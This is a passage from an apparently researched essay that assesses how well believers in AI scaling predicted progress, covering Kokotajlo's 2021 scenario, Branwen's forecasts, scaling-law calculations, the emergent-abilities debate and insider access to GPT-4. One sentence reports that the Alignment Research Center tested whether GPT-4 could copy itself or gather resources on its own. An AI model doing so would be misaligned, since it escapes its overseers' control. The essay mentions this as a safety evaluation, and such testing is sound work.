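The last column sums the yearly counts. Spicer's totals list 8 predictions as partly right and 6 as wrong, which makes 33 with the fully right ones, but he also gives the total as 35. He recorded 33 himself and found two more with the help of an AI model, so he may have included those two in only some of his figures. He reports a mean correctness of 1.43 out of 2, but his yearly counts give 1.34 and his printed totals give 1.39. On any of these figures, Kokotajlo got more than half of the predictions fully right. Spicer thought the technical predictions generally did better than those about society.

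The difficulty scores make the record look less impressive. Spicer multiplied correctness by difficulty for each prediction and got an average of 3.37 out of 10. Dividing that by the mean correctness gives an average difficulty of about 2.4 for what Kokotajlo got right, with partly right answers counting half. That is between what experts agreed on (2) and speculation that followed a trend (3). The same calculation gives 3.0 for Isaac Asimov, whom Arb scored at 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 overall. Asimov was right much less often, but he was predicting an average of 36 years ahead. By Spicer's grading, Kokotajlo was mostly right about things that a well-informed person could have expected from existing trends, though few people in 2021 were that well informed or wrote such expectations down.

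Spicer did the grading in about an hour, mostly by intuition, with a few quick searches. He admired the scenario. He changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, who later wrote a second scenario, AI 2027, with Kokotajlo. Lifland did not check every prediction carefully and does not endorse all the scores.

Others disagreed with some of Spicer's grades. Spicer listed the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the most impressive, while Collier counted it as a miss, and Kokotajlo agreed with her. Spicer thought the prediction that hype would begin to fade in 2024 was one of the worst, but a reader found it "completely on the money". When Spicer had the AI model o3-mini grade the earlier predictions, its correctness scores differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a scale that goes up to 2. The model could not search the web, which explains some of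 the difference.

Kokotajlo had challenged future critics to produce an equally detailed scenario that they had written in 2021. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who mocks his mistakes, but Spicer did not grade a skeptic's scenario from the same month for comparison. Such a scenario might also have been right on many points, such as by predicting that chatbots would still invent facts and self-driving cars would still be rare.

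### Where the scenario went wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then lists exceptions. In his scenario, the US restricted chip exports to China in mid-2024, but the restrictions came in late 2022. He also predicted that AI would reach expert level at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero did so in late 2022. Both events happened earlier than he expected, so his errors weren't all the result of excitement about AI.

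Cicero also reached that level by a different route. In the scenario, developers put a giant model inside a bureaucracy and train the whole system by reinforcement learning. Meta instead combined many small models in a design made for this one game, which suggests that Diplomacy was easier than Kokotajlo had thought. He was right about what agents would be able to do by 2025, but he had expected general-purpose agents to come from training on games. Companies trained them on mathematics, programming and web research instead, and he told Collier that his version was "totally wrong".

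The scenario's largest miss was its prediction about propaganda. It has companies and political groups using AI to persuade and censor people from 2024 to 2026, until liberals and conservatives no longer use the same technology. Kokotajlo admitted that he had "basically missed this". He wondered whether the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing, which shouldn't earn him credit, but he still concluded that he was probably wrong.

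In the scenario, enough new chip factories also open by 2024 to ease the chip shortage. Spicer counted seven that had opened since 2022, but only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Kokotajlo expected AI assistants to play video games with their users, but had not worked out how much it would cost for a model to process the game's images, or how little extra revenue this would bring.

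Collier suggested that the forecaster had underestimated how long things take in the physical world. The forecaster replied that the factories were only one example, and that he had also predicted no self-driving cars. Waymo operates in 11 US cities, so that prediction was too cautious.

### Branwen's forecasts for 2022 to 2024

In May 2022, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* made a long list of forecasts for the next two years, without probabilities. Branwen later added notes in square brackets on the outcomes of many of them and left the original wording unchanged.

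One of Branwen's clearest successes was a forecast about model size. In March 2022, DeepMind found that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. It built Chinchilla to show that, for the same compute, a smaller model trained on more text does better. Branwen concluded that dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, would peak in size with PaLM. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* later described such a decline. The two best models available to download at that point had 123 billion and 70 billion parameters, and both did better on benchmarks than the original GPT-4.

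The forecast followed directly from a public result, so it didn't require much foresight. But Kokotajlo, writing before Chinchilla, had expected models with trillions of parameters by 2025. Only some mixture-of-experts models, which use a few of their many specialized parts at a time, are that large.

Branwen also wrote that "morally, video is solved", meaning that generating good video now needed only engineering and more compute. In February 2024, three months before his two years were up, OpenAI showed Sora, which could make videos up to a minute long from a written description. He had expected that whoever built such a program would probably keep the model itself private, and OpenAI did. His forecast that someone would get around to generating music also came true when the companies Suno and Udio released music generators.

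His worst mistake was to forecast that fear of bad publicity would stop large companies from opening powerful models to the public. This led him to expect, also wrongly, that new abilities would go unnoticed because so few people could try the models, and that a company with a good general-purpose agent would not even rent out access to it. In his later note he says he does not feel bad about missing ChatGPT's effect, since nobody can predict what will suddenly convince the public. That is a good excuse for not foreseeing ChatGPT, but it hardly excuses stating so flatly that companies would hold back. Had he given that forecast a probability of 70%, the mistake would have counted much less against him.

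Several other forecasts were never properly tested. Branwen expected the largest vision models to stop falling for adversarial examples, pictures altered slightly to fool a program. By 2025 researchers had mostly abandoned the question. He also hoped for a larger version of Gato, a DeepMind program that could chat, play games and control a robot arm. After ChatGPT, Google merged its two AI laboratories and had them build a competitor instead. In these cases the theory may have been right, but he had also predicted what companies would build, and they built something else.

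He forecast "no major progress" in self-driving cars, which is hard to grade because Waymo expanded during those two years while Cruise took its cars off the road. "China, overrated probably" is too vague to grade. He also expected at least one big surprise, which was almost certain to come true, and suggested it might be in mathematics. In July 2024, two months after the forecast period ended, DeepMind's programs solved four of the six problems from that year's Mathematical Olympiad. Branwen thinks the surprise was ChatGPT.

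### Failed forecasts of size, cost and date

Other believers extended the growth in model size much too far. GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and another jump of that size would have led to about 20 trillion parameters. Alexander's 2020 remark about models with 100 trillion parameters, which Vitor later held against him, was not unusual. Others on LessWrong thought the trend pointed to such models within a few years. People who trained large models were reportedly confident of seeing one before 2030, but not within two years. DeepMind's Chinchilla result then removed the main reason to build one.

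Soon after GPT-3 came out, another LessWrong writer expected Google, Facebook and similar companies to start projects a hundred times larger within months. Nine months later the writer called the post "shrill" and regretted not making more concrete predictions. GPT-4 came out almost three years after GPT-3 and, by outside estimates, used about 70 times as much compute. The forecast was roughly right about the size of the next big step, but far too early.

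*My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023*, a blog post, discusses the boldest forecast of a date. In 2020 its author predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was one to three years away, based on a short version of the pretraining argument. The author thought GPT-3 was already getting close to human performance at using language, but conceded in August 2023 that GPT-4 still made too many mistakes to do most jobs reliably. The forecast also depended on major improvements in network design, but no new design had clearly outperformed small changes to GPT-2's.

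The author still believed that predicting the next word was enough and that only the timing was wrong. The author moved the window to between 2026 and 2038, applying a joke rule that any software engineer's estimate should be multiplied by six. A forecast that misses and is then given a 12-year window is hard to count as knowledge, even if it eventually comes true. Kokotajlo told Collier that Dario Amodei had also been too optimistic about AGI arriving by now, as had a few other people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic. He considered them far fewer than the people who had spent years dismissing AGI as science fiction. That may be a fair comparison, but an investor or a government that had planned for the believers' dates would still have gone badly wrong.

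The trend in OpenAI's 2018 analysis misled people in the opposite direction. OpenAI had found that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year. Some people in the community who believed in scaling extended this trend and found that a single run would cost around $1 trillion by 2025. Since nobody could pay that, they argued that growth would have to stop by then, and that progress and investment would collapse unless AGI arrived first. They concluded that AGI was probably a long way off.

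The doubling time turned out to be roughly 6 to 10 months. From 2018 to 2025, doubling every 3.4 months would multiply compute by about 27 million, while doubling every 6 to 10 months multiplies it by between 340 and 16,000. Growth at the slower rate was affordable, so it could continue. Anyone who trusted the 3.4-month trend got the wrong cost for 2025 and a mistaken reason to expect a crash.

### Lesser-known forecasts

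On 21 March 2019, five weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2, a LessWrong member predicted that GPT-3 would probably appear in 2020, have between 100 billion and a trillion parameters, and train on 400 gigabytes of text. Even the low end of that parameter range was 67 times the size of GPT-2. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, trained on 570 gigabytes of filtered text. The member also wrongly predicted that GPT-3 would learn from pictures and draw them, and that OpenAI would keep it secret until 2021. Branwen commented that it would have been wiser to predict the abilities without assuming that OpenAI would put them all in one model. In January 2021, OpenAI announced the first DALL-E, a separate program that drew pictures from text.

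*Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025*, by another member of the same community, covers a more ordinary list. One prediction was that by the end of 2023 several people would have well-paid programming jobs while publicly admitting that they could not program and left everything to AI. It got a C-minus because it took a few more years than expected. Another prediction, that Donald Trump would win the 2024 election if the courts did not bar him from running, came true. Some people in the community claim better records that nobody can check. One LessWrong commenter said that progress in machine learning was really easy to predict, but would not share any predictions in enough detail to convince others.

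Two forecasts from 2020 were based directly on GPT-3's results and were still too low. *Predictions for GPT-N* examined how scores on 63 tests changed across the eight sizes of GPT-3, judging most of the curves by eye. Its author did not expect further scaling to bring outstanding results on several of the tests, including HellaSwag. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden fitted curves to the same models' results and doubted that the next hundredfold increase in compute would be enough to master many of the benchmarks. GPT-4 used somewhat less than a hundred times GPT-3's compute and scored 95% on HellaSwag, about as well as people do.

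Better use of compute explains part of that error. Finnveden's curves assumed that developers would keep training models as Kaplan and colleagues had recommended, and his follow-up, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, notes that the Chinchilla results implied faster progress. Both authors had the public data and took scaling seriously enough to calculate its effects, but a less careful believer who just expected the next model to be amazing would have predicted the HellaSwag result more accurately.

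## Whether believers predicted abilities or only falling error

The scaling laws of 2020 predicted only loss. To predict that a larger model would pass an exam or write a working program, believers also had to infer abilities from loss. Most did this by intuition. A few tried to calculate it, and their results are the best evidence of how well anyone could have predicted abilities.

### Branwen's calculation

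A short calculation in *The Scaling Hypothesis* shows the gap between predicting error and predicting abilities. By the formula fitted to the GPT-3 models, a thousand times GPT-3's compute would lower the loss from 1.73 to 1.24, or by 28%. Branwen asked what a cut of that size would bring if GPT-3 had gained so much by halving GPT-2's loss. But he had compared a loss measured in base-2 logarithms with one measured in natural logarithms, and GPT-3's loss was about 25% lower than GPT-2's, not half.

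Other figures support the correction. Lukas Finnveden's chart of the GPT-3 models shows a loss of 2.2 for the model closest to GPT-2 in size. *GPT-4 Predictions*, a February 2023 post by Stephen McAleese, estimates that GPT-3 used about 200 times GPT-2's compute. By Branwen's own formula, that much extra compute cuts the loss by 22%.

The mistake made GPT-3 look like a much bigger step than it was, and the next step look small by comparison. In consistent units, a thousandfold increase in compute would lower the loss about as much as the move from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had. Someone impressed by GPT-3 therefore had slightly better grounds than Branwen realized for expecting to be impressed again. Outside estimates put GPT-4's compute at about 70 times GPT-3's, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.41, 18% lower than GPT-3's.

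None of these percentages shows what the model will be able to do, and Branwen acknowledged this. When he asked what larger models would learn, he answered, "I don't know," and said he knew of no one who did. In a footnote dated December 2020, he added that nobody had correctly predicted the specific abilities of GPT-2 or GPT-3 on record. He also wrote that almost no researcher would say what a model with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters could do.

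Even the forecast of falling loss did not fully convince him until GPT-3 matched the published trend. He knew the scaling papers and was sympathetic to them, but he had suspected that the curves were starting to bend.

Branwen did make one forecast about abilities. Judging the graphs by eye, he thought models would master many benchmarks by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters, including WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, up from 81.6% for GPT-3.5. Scores rose as he predicted, but he never said what score would count as mastery, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size. He also noticed that the standard benchmarks had largely missed what impressed him most about GPT-3. No one would have expected its jokes or its mostly working JavaScript from its scores.

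The formula doesn't give dates either. Branwen's date of 2038 for an affordable model with a human's loss relied on falling costs. He also calculated that someone would reach that loss in 2027 if the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months. Both dates use the same curve, so the 11-year gap comes entirely from assumptions about money and hardware. He called the whole extrapolation irresponsible, and the estimate of human loss rested on a few scattered benchmarks.

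### From loss to test scores

Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) was a more careful attempt. He used the eight GPT-3 models to see how test scores rose as loss fell, and Kaplan and colleagues' formulas to work out how much compute a lower loss would require. He avoided plotting scores directly against size because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens. That was far more text than the small models could use efficiently, so they looked too good next to the largest, and a curve drawn through all eight would have understated the benefit of scaling up.

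Finnveden sorted the tests into 11 categories and rescaled the scores so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best possible result. Most categories improved at similar, fairly steady rates. The main exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words, and a set of questions written to fool language models. In arithmetic and unscrambling, scores stayed flat across several model sizes and then rose sharply. He thought such narrow tasks depend on a trick, and that once a model learns the trick, it gets nearly every question right. He expected broader abilities to develop more smoothly.

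He estimated from the fitted curves that near-perfect scores would take at least a thousand times more compute, at a cost of about $1 billion. He warned that his S-shaped curves were more likely to be too low than too high, and that better methods might make training ten or a hundred times more efficient within five years.

When Google published results for PaLM in April 2022, Finnveden added them to his graph. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* reports that the average across categories landed on the curve, though PaLM did better than the curve on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and worse on factual questions and pronouns. Finnveden gave little importance to the average because the category weights were arbitrary. He was also slightly disappointed by it, since he thought two years of better methods should have put PaLM above the curve.

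In May 2023 he added GPT-4, this time estimating its loss with the formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla work. OpenAI had reported results for only four of his more than twenty benchmarks. On average, GPT-4's results on those four were on trend. It scored above the trend on school science questions, about as expected on HellaSwag, and below the trend on WinoGrande and a reading test that involves arithmetic.

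This suggests his 2020 forecast for HellaSwag was too low mostly because of the step from compute to loss, which the Chinchilla results later changed. The step from loss to scores worked well on average. But by 2023 he had also fitted the curves to PaLM's results, and GPT-4's position on the graph depended on an outside guess at its compute.

McAleese tried something similar a month before GPT-4's release. He guessed how many chips OpenAI had used and for how long, and arrived at 18 times GPT-3's compute. The Chinchilla formula gives the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

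L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text were. McAleese assumed 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, which makes the other two terms 0.06 and 0.12 and the total 1.87. These losses are not comparable with Branwen's, because DeepMind used different text and divided it into tokens differently. McAleese then drew a straight line through the MMLU scores of five earlier models and extended it to a loss of 1.87.

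| Model | Calculated loss | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters | 2.13 | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 | 2.00 | 43.9% |
| Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters | 1.99 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 1.93 | 67.6% |
| PaLM | 1.92 | 69.3% |
| GPT-4, as McAleese predicted | 1.87 | 78.9% |
| GPT-4, as OpenAI reported | not given | 86.4% |

McAleese later called his prediction fairly accurate because it was within about 8% of the true score. A reader objected that it makes more sense to compare mistakes near the top of a scale. McAleese had expected GPT-4 to get 21% of the questions wrong, but it got 14% wrong, so he had predicted about 50% more mistakes than it made. His score forecast was 7.5 points too low, while a forecast that repeated the existing record of 75.2% would have been 11 points too low. Before the release, nostalgebraist had written in *gpt-4 prediction*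 that nobody could make such numerical forecasts in a more than "trivially informed" way, a claim that was only a little too harsh on this evidence.

Much of McAleese's error came from underestimating GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI later estimated it at about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, four times his figure. With that number, the formula gives a loss of about 1.83, and his line gives an MMLU score of 86% to 88%, depending on how OpenAI divided the compute between model size and training text. The close match with GPT-4's actual score must be partly luck, because GPT-3 and Gopher have almost the same calculated loss, yet their scores differ by 16 points. The line also reaches 100% at a loss of 1.77, so it would have to bend before then.

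McAleese thought he could have made these predictions in early 2021 without losing much accuracy. That seems wrong, because the Chinchilla formula and four of the five models on his line didn't exist yet. A believer in 2020 could have calculated GPT-4's approximate loss for a given amount of compute, but had only GPT-3 and its smaller versions from which to estimate what exam score that loss would correspond to.

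### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI was better placed than any outsider to make predictions, because it could train small models exactly as it would train the large one. It predicted GPT-4's final loss and also its performance on part of HumanEval, a set of exercises in which a model writes short Python functions. OpenAI based the HumanEval forecast on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded it before GPT-4's training finished.

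The method worked because OpenAI changed what it measured. On an ordinary test, a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and one that solves it once in a hundred both look like failures. The logarithm of the success rate shows that the second is ten times better. OpenAI found that the average of this logarithm over many problems followed an approximate power law:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

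Here α and k are constants fitted to the small models. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and published the chart for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It said its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

This is a forecast of an ability, and it is much more precise than anything believers had published. But a small model's success rate on a problem can be measured only if the model sometimes solves it, and OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems, where a completely new ability would have appeared, out of the groups. Even within the range the forecast covered, larger models were sometimes less likely to solve a particular problem.

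OpenAI also gave an example where extending the trend would have led to a wrong prediction. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model judges a bet by the odds at the time or by how it turned out. Among smaller models, scores had fallen as size increased, but GPT-4 reversed that trend. OpenAI published no advance forecast for the bar exam or MMLU. It said it planned to register predictions for a range of abilities before future training runs began.

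### The dispute over emergent abilities

Some leading believers had already said in print that they could not predict specific abilities. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) described a "paradoxical combination" of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities. The group worked at Anthropic and included Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had helped work out the scaling laws.

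Their examples were sudden jumps in ability. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the full model got 80%. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, close to guessing, while the full model scored 60%. In a set of Google models that wrote programs, the share of attempts that worked rose from 6% to 13% when the model doubled in size, after improving very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

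Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than for a season. Loss is an average over an enormous range of text, and any one task is such a small part of that range that performance on it can change abruptly without moving the average. They also argued that a large model may have abilities nobody knows about until someone happens to give it the right prompt.

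On this account, the believers could justify spending more on larger models without foreseeing what GPT-4 would be able to do. Lower loss tended to go with better results across many tasks, so a company could expect a larger model to be broadly more useful.

Four months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named and defined the jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. They listed dozens of examples from earlier research. Some were techniques, such as asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering, which began to help with maths problems only at around 100 billion parameters.

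In one of their cases, GPT-3's developers misread a failure that scale later overcame, even though they had just produced the best evidence for the scaling hypothesis. GPT-3 had done no better than chance at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suggested that its design or training might be to blame, since it reads text in only one direction, and proposed a model of similar size that reads in both. Google's PaLM also reads in one direction. Its 62-billion-parameter version failed too, but the 540-billion-parameter version did better than chance.

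Wei and colleagues called tasks that current models can't do "prime candidates" for future emergence. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin called the strong scaling hypothesis unfalsifiable because it is open-ended in this way.

The main challenge came a month after GPT-4's release, when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the tests. If a task has ten steps, a single wrong step ruins the answer, and mistakes are independent, the chance of a right answer is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

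| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

As accuracy per step rises smoothly from 0.80 to 0.95, success on the whole task rises from 11% to 60%. The effect is even more misleading at lower accuracies, where a researcher could miss the progress entirely, because models with accuracies of 0.50 and 0.60 would probably both get no answers right on a test of 100 questions. Janus had used the same arithmetic against nostalgebraist, and here it is applied to what a forecaster can see in advance.

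Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit for answers with most of the digits right, the curve became smooth. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, small models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring methods. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other required the model to rank the right answer first among several options.

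Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual improvement. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved in small models while accuracy stayed near chance. But they could not tell from the loss at what size accuracy would start to rise. Scores can also depend on details that have little to do with the ability being measured. Branwen pointed out that GPT-3 divides numbers into irregular chunks, and that adding commas to the numbers markedly improved its five-digit addition.

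Later experiments showed that scoring explains many jumps but not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes a test on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, using two measures that can change gradually. These were the probability a model gave to the right answer and the Brier score, which measures the error in the probabilities it gave to all four options. Both began to improve only once loss had fallen below a certain point, just as ordinary accuracy did. Knowing that threshold would help a forecaster, but there is no way to find it using only smaller models.

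*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives another reason why jumps may be real. In its experiments, small models learned addition and were then tested on longer numbers than they had trained on. The models differed only in their random starting values, yet their results fell into separate clusters, even under a gradual measure. If large models behave the same way, a company that can afford only one large training run may get or miss an ability partly by chance.

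Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns of hindsight bias, because researchers tend to find a measure that improves smoothly only after they have seen the jump. It adds that people often care about the measure that jumps. For example, a program that is nearly right can still crash, and an accountant needs every digit of a sum to be correct.

The scoring argument weakens the believers' more dramatic talk of abilities appearing from nowhere. But it also means that believers who expected steady improvement even while scores stayed at zero were often right about what was happening, and that skeptics who took the zeros as proof of a missing ability were reading too much into them.

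### Predicting abilities since 2024

Researchers have had six years to turn the scaling laws into forecasts of abilities, and they still lack a general method. Even multiple-choice tests, which looked like the easy case, have proved hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probabilities that models give to wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 30% to 40%. It now gets the question right if the most likely wrong answer stays at 35%, but still gets it wrong if that answer rises to 45%. A forecast therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well.

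*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider record and cites Lourie's earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. Performance on some tasks gets worse, and on others it gets worse before it gets better. The paper also reports a more encouraging result from 2025, that models trained on the same text have the same abilities when they have the same loss, whatever their size or design. This can hold even when nobody knows in advance what those abilities are.

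The condition about text matters a great deal. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites research in which models with identical loss differed substantially on other tasks. OpenAI changed the training text between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and included some of the practice problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The GSM8K score rose from 57% for GPT-3.5 to 92% for GPT-4. Scale alone can't explain that improvement, and no curve drawn from GPT-3 could have accounted for the change in text.

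Even the laws for loss are harder to measure than they look in the clean charts of 2020. Lourie and colleagues trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied the settings that developers choose before training, such as how much each step adjusts the model. They found no law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, but got an accurate one when they tried 256. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, which helps explain why different groups had reached contradictory conclusions about how to divide compute between model size and training text.

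Branwen's point about pronouns raises another difficulty. If the most revealing errors barely affect the average loss, then the average is a poor basis for forecasts. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticizes the usual formulas for assuming that average loss is enough to predict every task. It proposes training a separate network to forecast from the losses on individual tokens and the model's earlier test scores. This method keeps the information that averaging discards, but lacks the simple curve that made the scaling laws so persuasive.

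*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), the most promising recent work, addresses small models' scores of zero by giving models varying amounts of help on a test. The researchers may show a model the beginning of a worked solution, show it the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. With enough help, even a very small model gets some answers right. Scores then rise smoothly with both the amount of help and the size of the model, so the researchers can fit one formula to both and use it to predict how a larger model would do with no help.

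They tried this on a family of models that scored close to zero on GSM8K until training reached about 10²² operations. Using only models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they forecast the score of a model trained with 10²³ to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations hardly helped. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

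If this holds for larger models, jumps like the one on MATH in 2022 would be much less surprising. Forecasters had almost no trend to extend there because earlier scores were near zero. But the largest model in that GSM8K test used only about a third of GPT-3's compute, and the method arrived more than three years after GPT-4. It also needs either problems with worked solutions or a stronger model that can already solve them. It can help forecast when a model will solve problems that people have thought to write down, but forecasters using it would still have been surprised by GPT-3's jokes.

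## What was public and what was known only to insiders

By the autumn of 2022, some people had already used GPT-4 and did not have to forecast what it could do. If most of the believers who predicted well had used it, or had friends who had, their record is evidence of good access more than good judgment. If so, insiders should have predicted better than outsiders who also believed in scaling, and progress should rarely have surprised the insiders.

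### Before GPT-3

| Date | Public | Known to insiders |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Baidu reports that larger networks recognize speech better | The team's unpublished experiments |
| 2017 | Baidu's study of scaling in four fields (December) | Amodei's memo on compute |
| May 2018 | OpenAI's "AI and Compute" | Some AI advisers privately take short timelines seriously |
| February 2019 | Results for four sizes of GPT-2 | The largest model itself, until November |
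| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI | How OpenAI will spend it |
| January 2020 | The scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues | GPT-3's size and budget and, by the spring, its results |

Even the evidence that first convinced Amodei of scaling was largely public. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), the team he joined at Baidu in November 2014 published a paper showing that speech recognition improved with model size.

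In December 2017, after Amodei had left Baidu, Joel Hestness and colleagues there published a more systematic study. They trained networks on growing amounts of data for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, and in each case the error fell as a power law. Better network designs lowered the curve but didn't make it steeper. For language, ten times as much data cut the error by only about 15%. A careful reader could have concluded that more data and larger models would keep helping with language, even without new ideas. But the study gave no reason to think that lower error would bring new abilities, and Hestness and colleagues expected each curve to flatten eventually.

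"AI and Compute" measured how fast the largest training runs were growing, but not what developers gained from the larger runs. It showed readers that laboratories were willing to keep paying for more compute. Amodei co-wrote it, so in this case an insider published part of the evidence for his own view.

The four sizes of GPT-2 were the first public evidence of how its abilities grew with scale, and they were ambiguous. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage, the smallest model got 46% right, the next two 55% and 60%, and the largest 63%. Each doubling in size added about 6 points between the smallest models but only 3 between the largest. A pessimist could see a curve levelling off, while an optimist could answer that even the largest model had not yet learned all it could from its training text. At 3 points per doubling, a model of GPT-3's size would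 have scored about 84%. GPT-3 scored 76% without examples in the prompt and 86% with them.

By January 2020 an outsider could do much better than that. Putting GPT-3's training compute into the formula Kaplan and colleagues had just published gives a predicted loss of about 1.76, close to the 1.73 from the line later fitted to the GPT-3 models. However, the outsider would have had to guess how much compute OpenAI would use. A guess of one-tenth of the actual amount gives a predicted loss of 1.98.

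The spending plan was therefore the most useful inside information. Big Technology reports that OpenAI gave the GPT-3 project 50% to 60% of the company's compute, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. The usual estimate of about $5 million covers only the final training run, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* notes that the research behind it cost much more. Staff who knew how much compute the project was getting had good reason to expect something large, but they could not discuss it freely. *OpenAI Under Fire* describes non-disclosure agreements and a ban on talking to the press.

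Outsiders had hints, though. Microsoft's investment was public, and OpenAI announced that the two companies would build a computing platform that "will scale to AGI". Branwen, who had no reported inside access, expected GPT-3 to have about 100 billion parameters. The LessWrong member's March 2019 forecast gave a range that included the true figure of 175 billion.

Some believers did keep their views private. One LessWrong member recalled a 2018 talk hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or regarded as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared others would conclude that AI was important without concluding that it was dangerous. A commenter on *Just Pivot to AI* wrote that an informal version of the scaling hypothesis was known well before 2019, and that spreading it while it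 was still secret had been extremely risky.

These accounts are recollections, and the first doesn't name the hosts. They describe people concealing an opinion, and neither mentions unpublished results that supported it. A milder version of the opinion had been in print since 2016, when Karnofsky published an essay on Open Philanthropy's view of AI. He wrote that a few broadly applicable approaches might bring rapid progress on a very wide range of intellectual tasks, and he named Amodei, Chris Olah and Steinhardt as the technical advisers he had talked to most.

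Google is the clearest case of a company that had the information and didn't act on it. Its researchers invented the transformer, the network design used in every GPT, and published it in June 2017. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's discussion of the journalist Steven Levy's reporting on OpenAI, Sutskever realized its value immediately. Big Technology writes that Google mostly left the discovery unused. If private knowledge were enough to explain who believed in scaling, Google's staff should have been ahead of OpenAI's, since Google had the inventors, the computers and an early look at the results.

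### Early access to GPT-4

| Date | Public | Known to insiders |
|---|---|---|
| March to June 2022 | DeepMind's Chinchilla, then Google's PaLM and Minerva | GPT-3.5 has finished training; OpenAI is working on GPT-4 |
| 17 July 2022 | Steinhardt publishes his forecasts | OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss |
| August 2022 | Rumours | GPT-4 finishes training; OpenAI recruits outside testers |
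| 31 October 2022 | Last forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Staff, testers and some partners have used GPT-4 |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT, built on GPT-3.5 | A much stronger model exists |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft's new Bing chatbot | Bing runs on GPT-4 |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | |

OpenAI's system card, the safety document it published with GPT-4, says the model finished training in August 2022. OpenAI then spent seven months testing and adjusting it. More than 50 outside experts helped test it, and the Alignment Research Center checked whether it could copy itself or gather resources on its own. Microsoft's researchers studied an early version. Microsoft also built its Bing chatbot on GPT-4, and the public used the chatbot for five weeks before Microsoft confirmed which model it ran on.

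OpenAI also recruited forecasters with strong measured track records to predict how different ways of releasing GPT-4 would affect competition between AI companies. So even a forecaster with no job in AI may have had inside information. One participant in both Hypermind's contest and the tournament withdrew from the MMLU question, among others, because he had known GPT-4's result "many months before the public". If his withdrawals included questions in the tournament, he knew by the end of October, at least four and a half months before the release.

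His disclosure started an argument about whether he should have withdrawn. One reader said prediction markets ought to encourage insider trading because it makes the forecasts more accurate. Another replied that OpenAI's staff and testers had promised to keep its secrets and would break that promise by betting on them. Nobody can tell how many other participants knew the result and did not withdraw.

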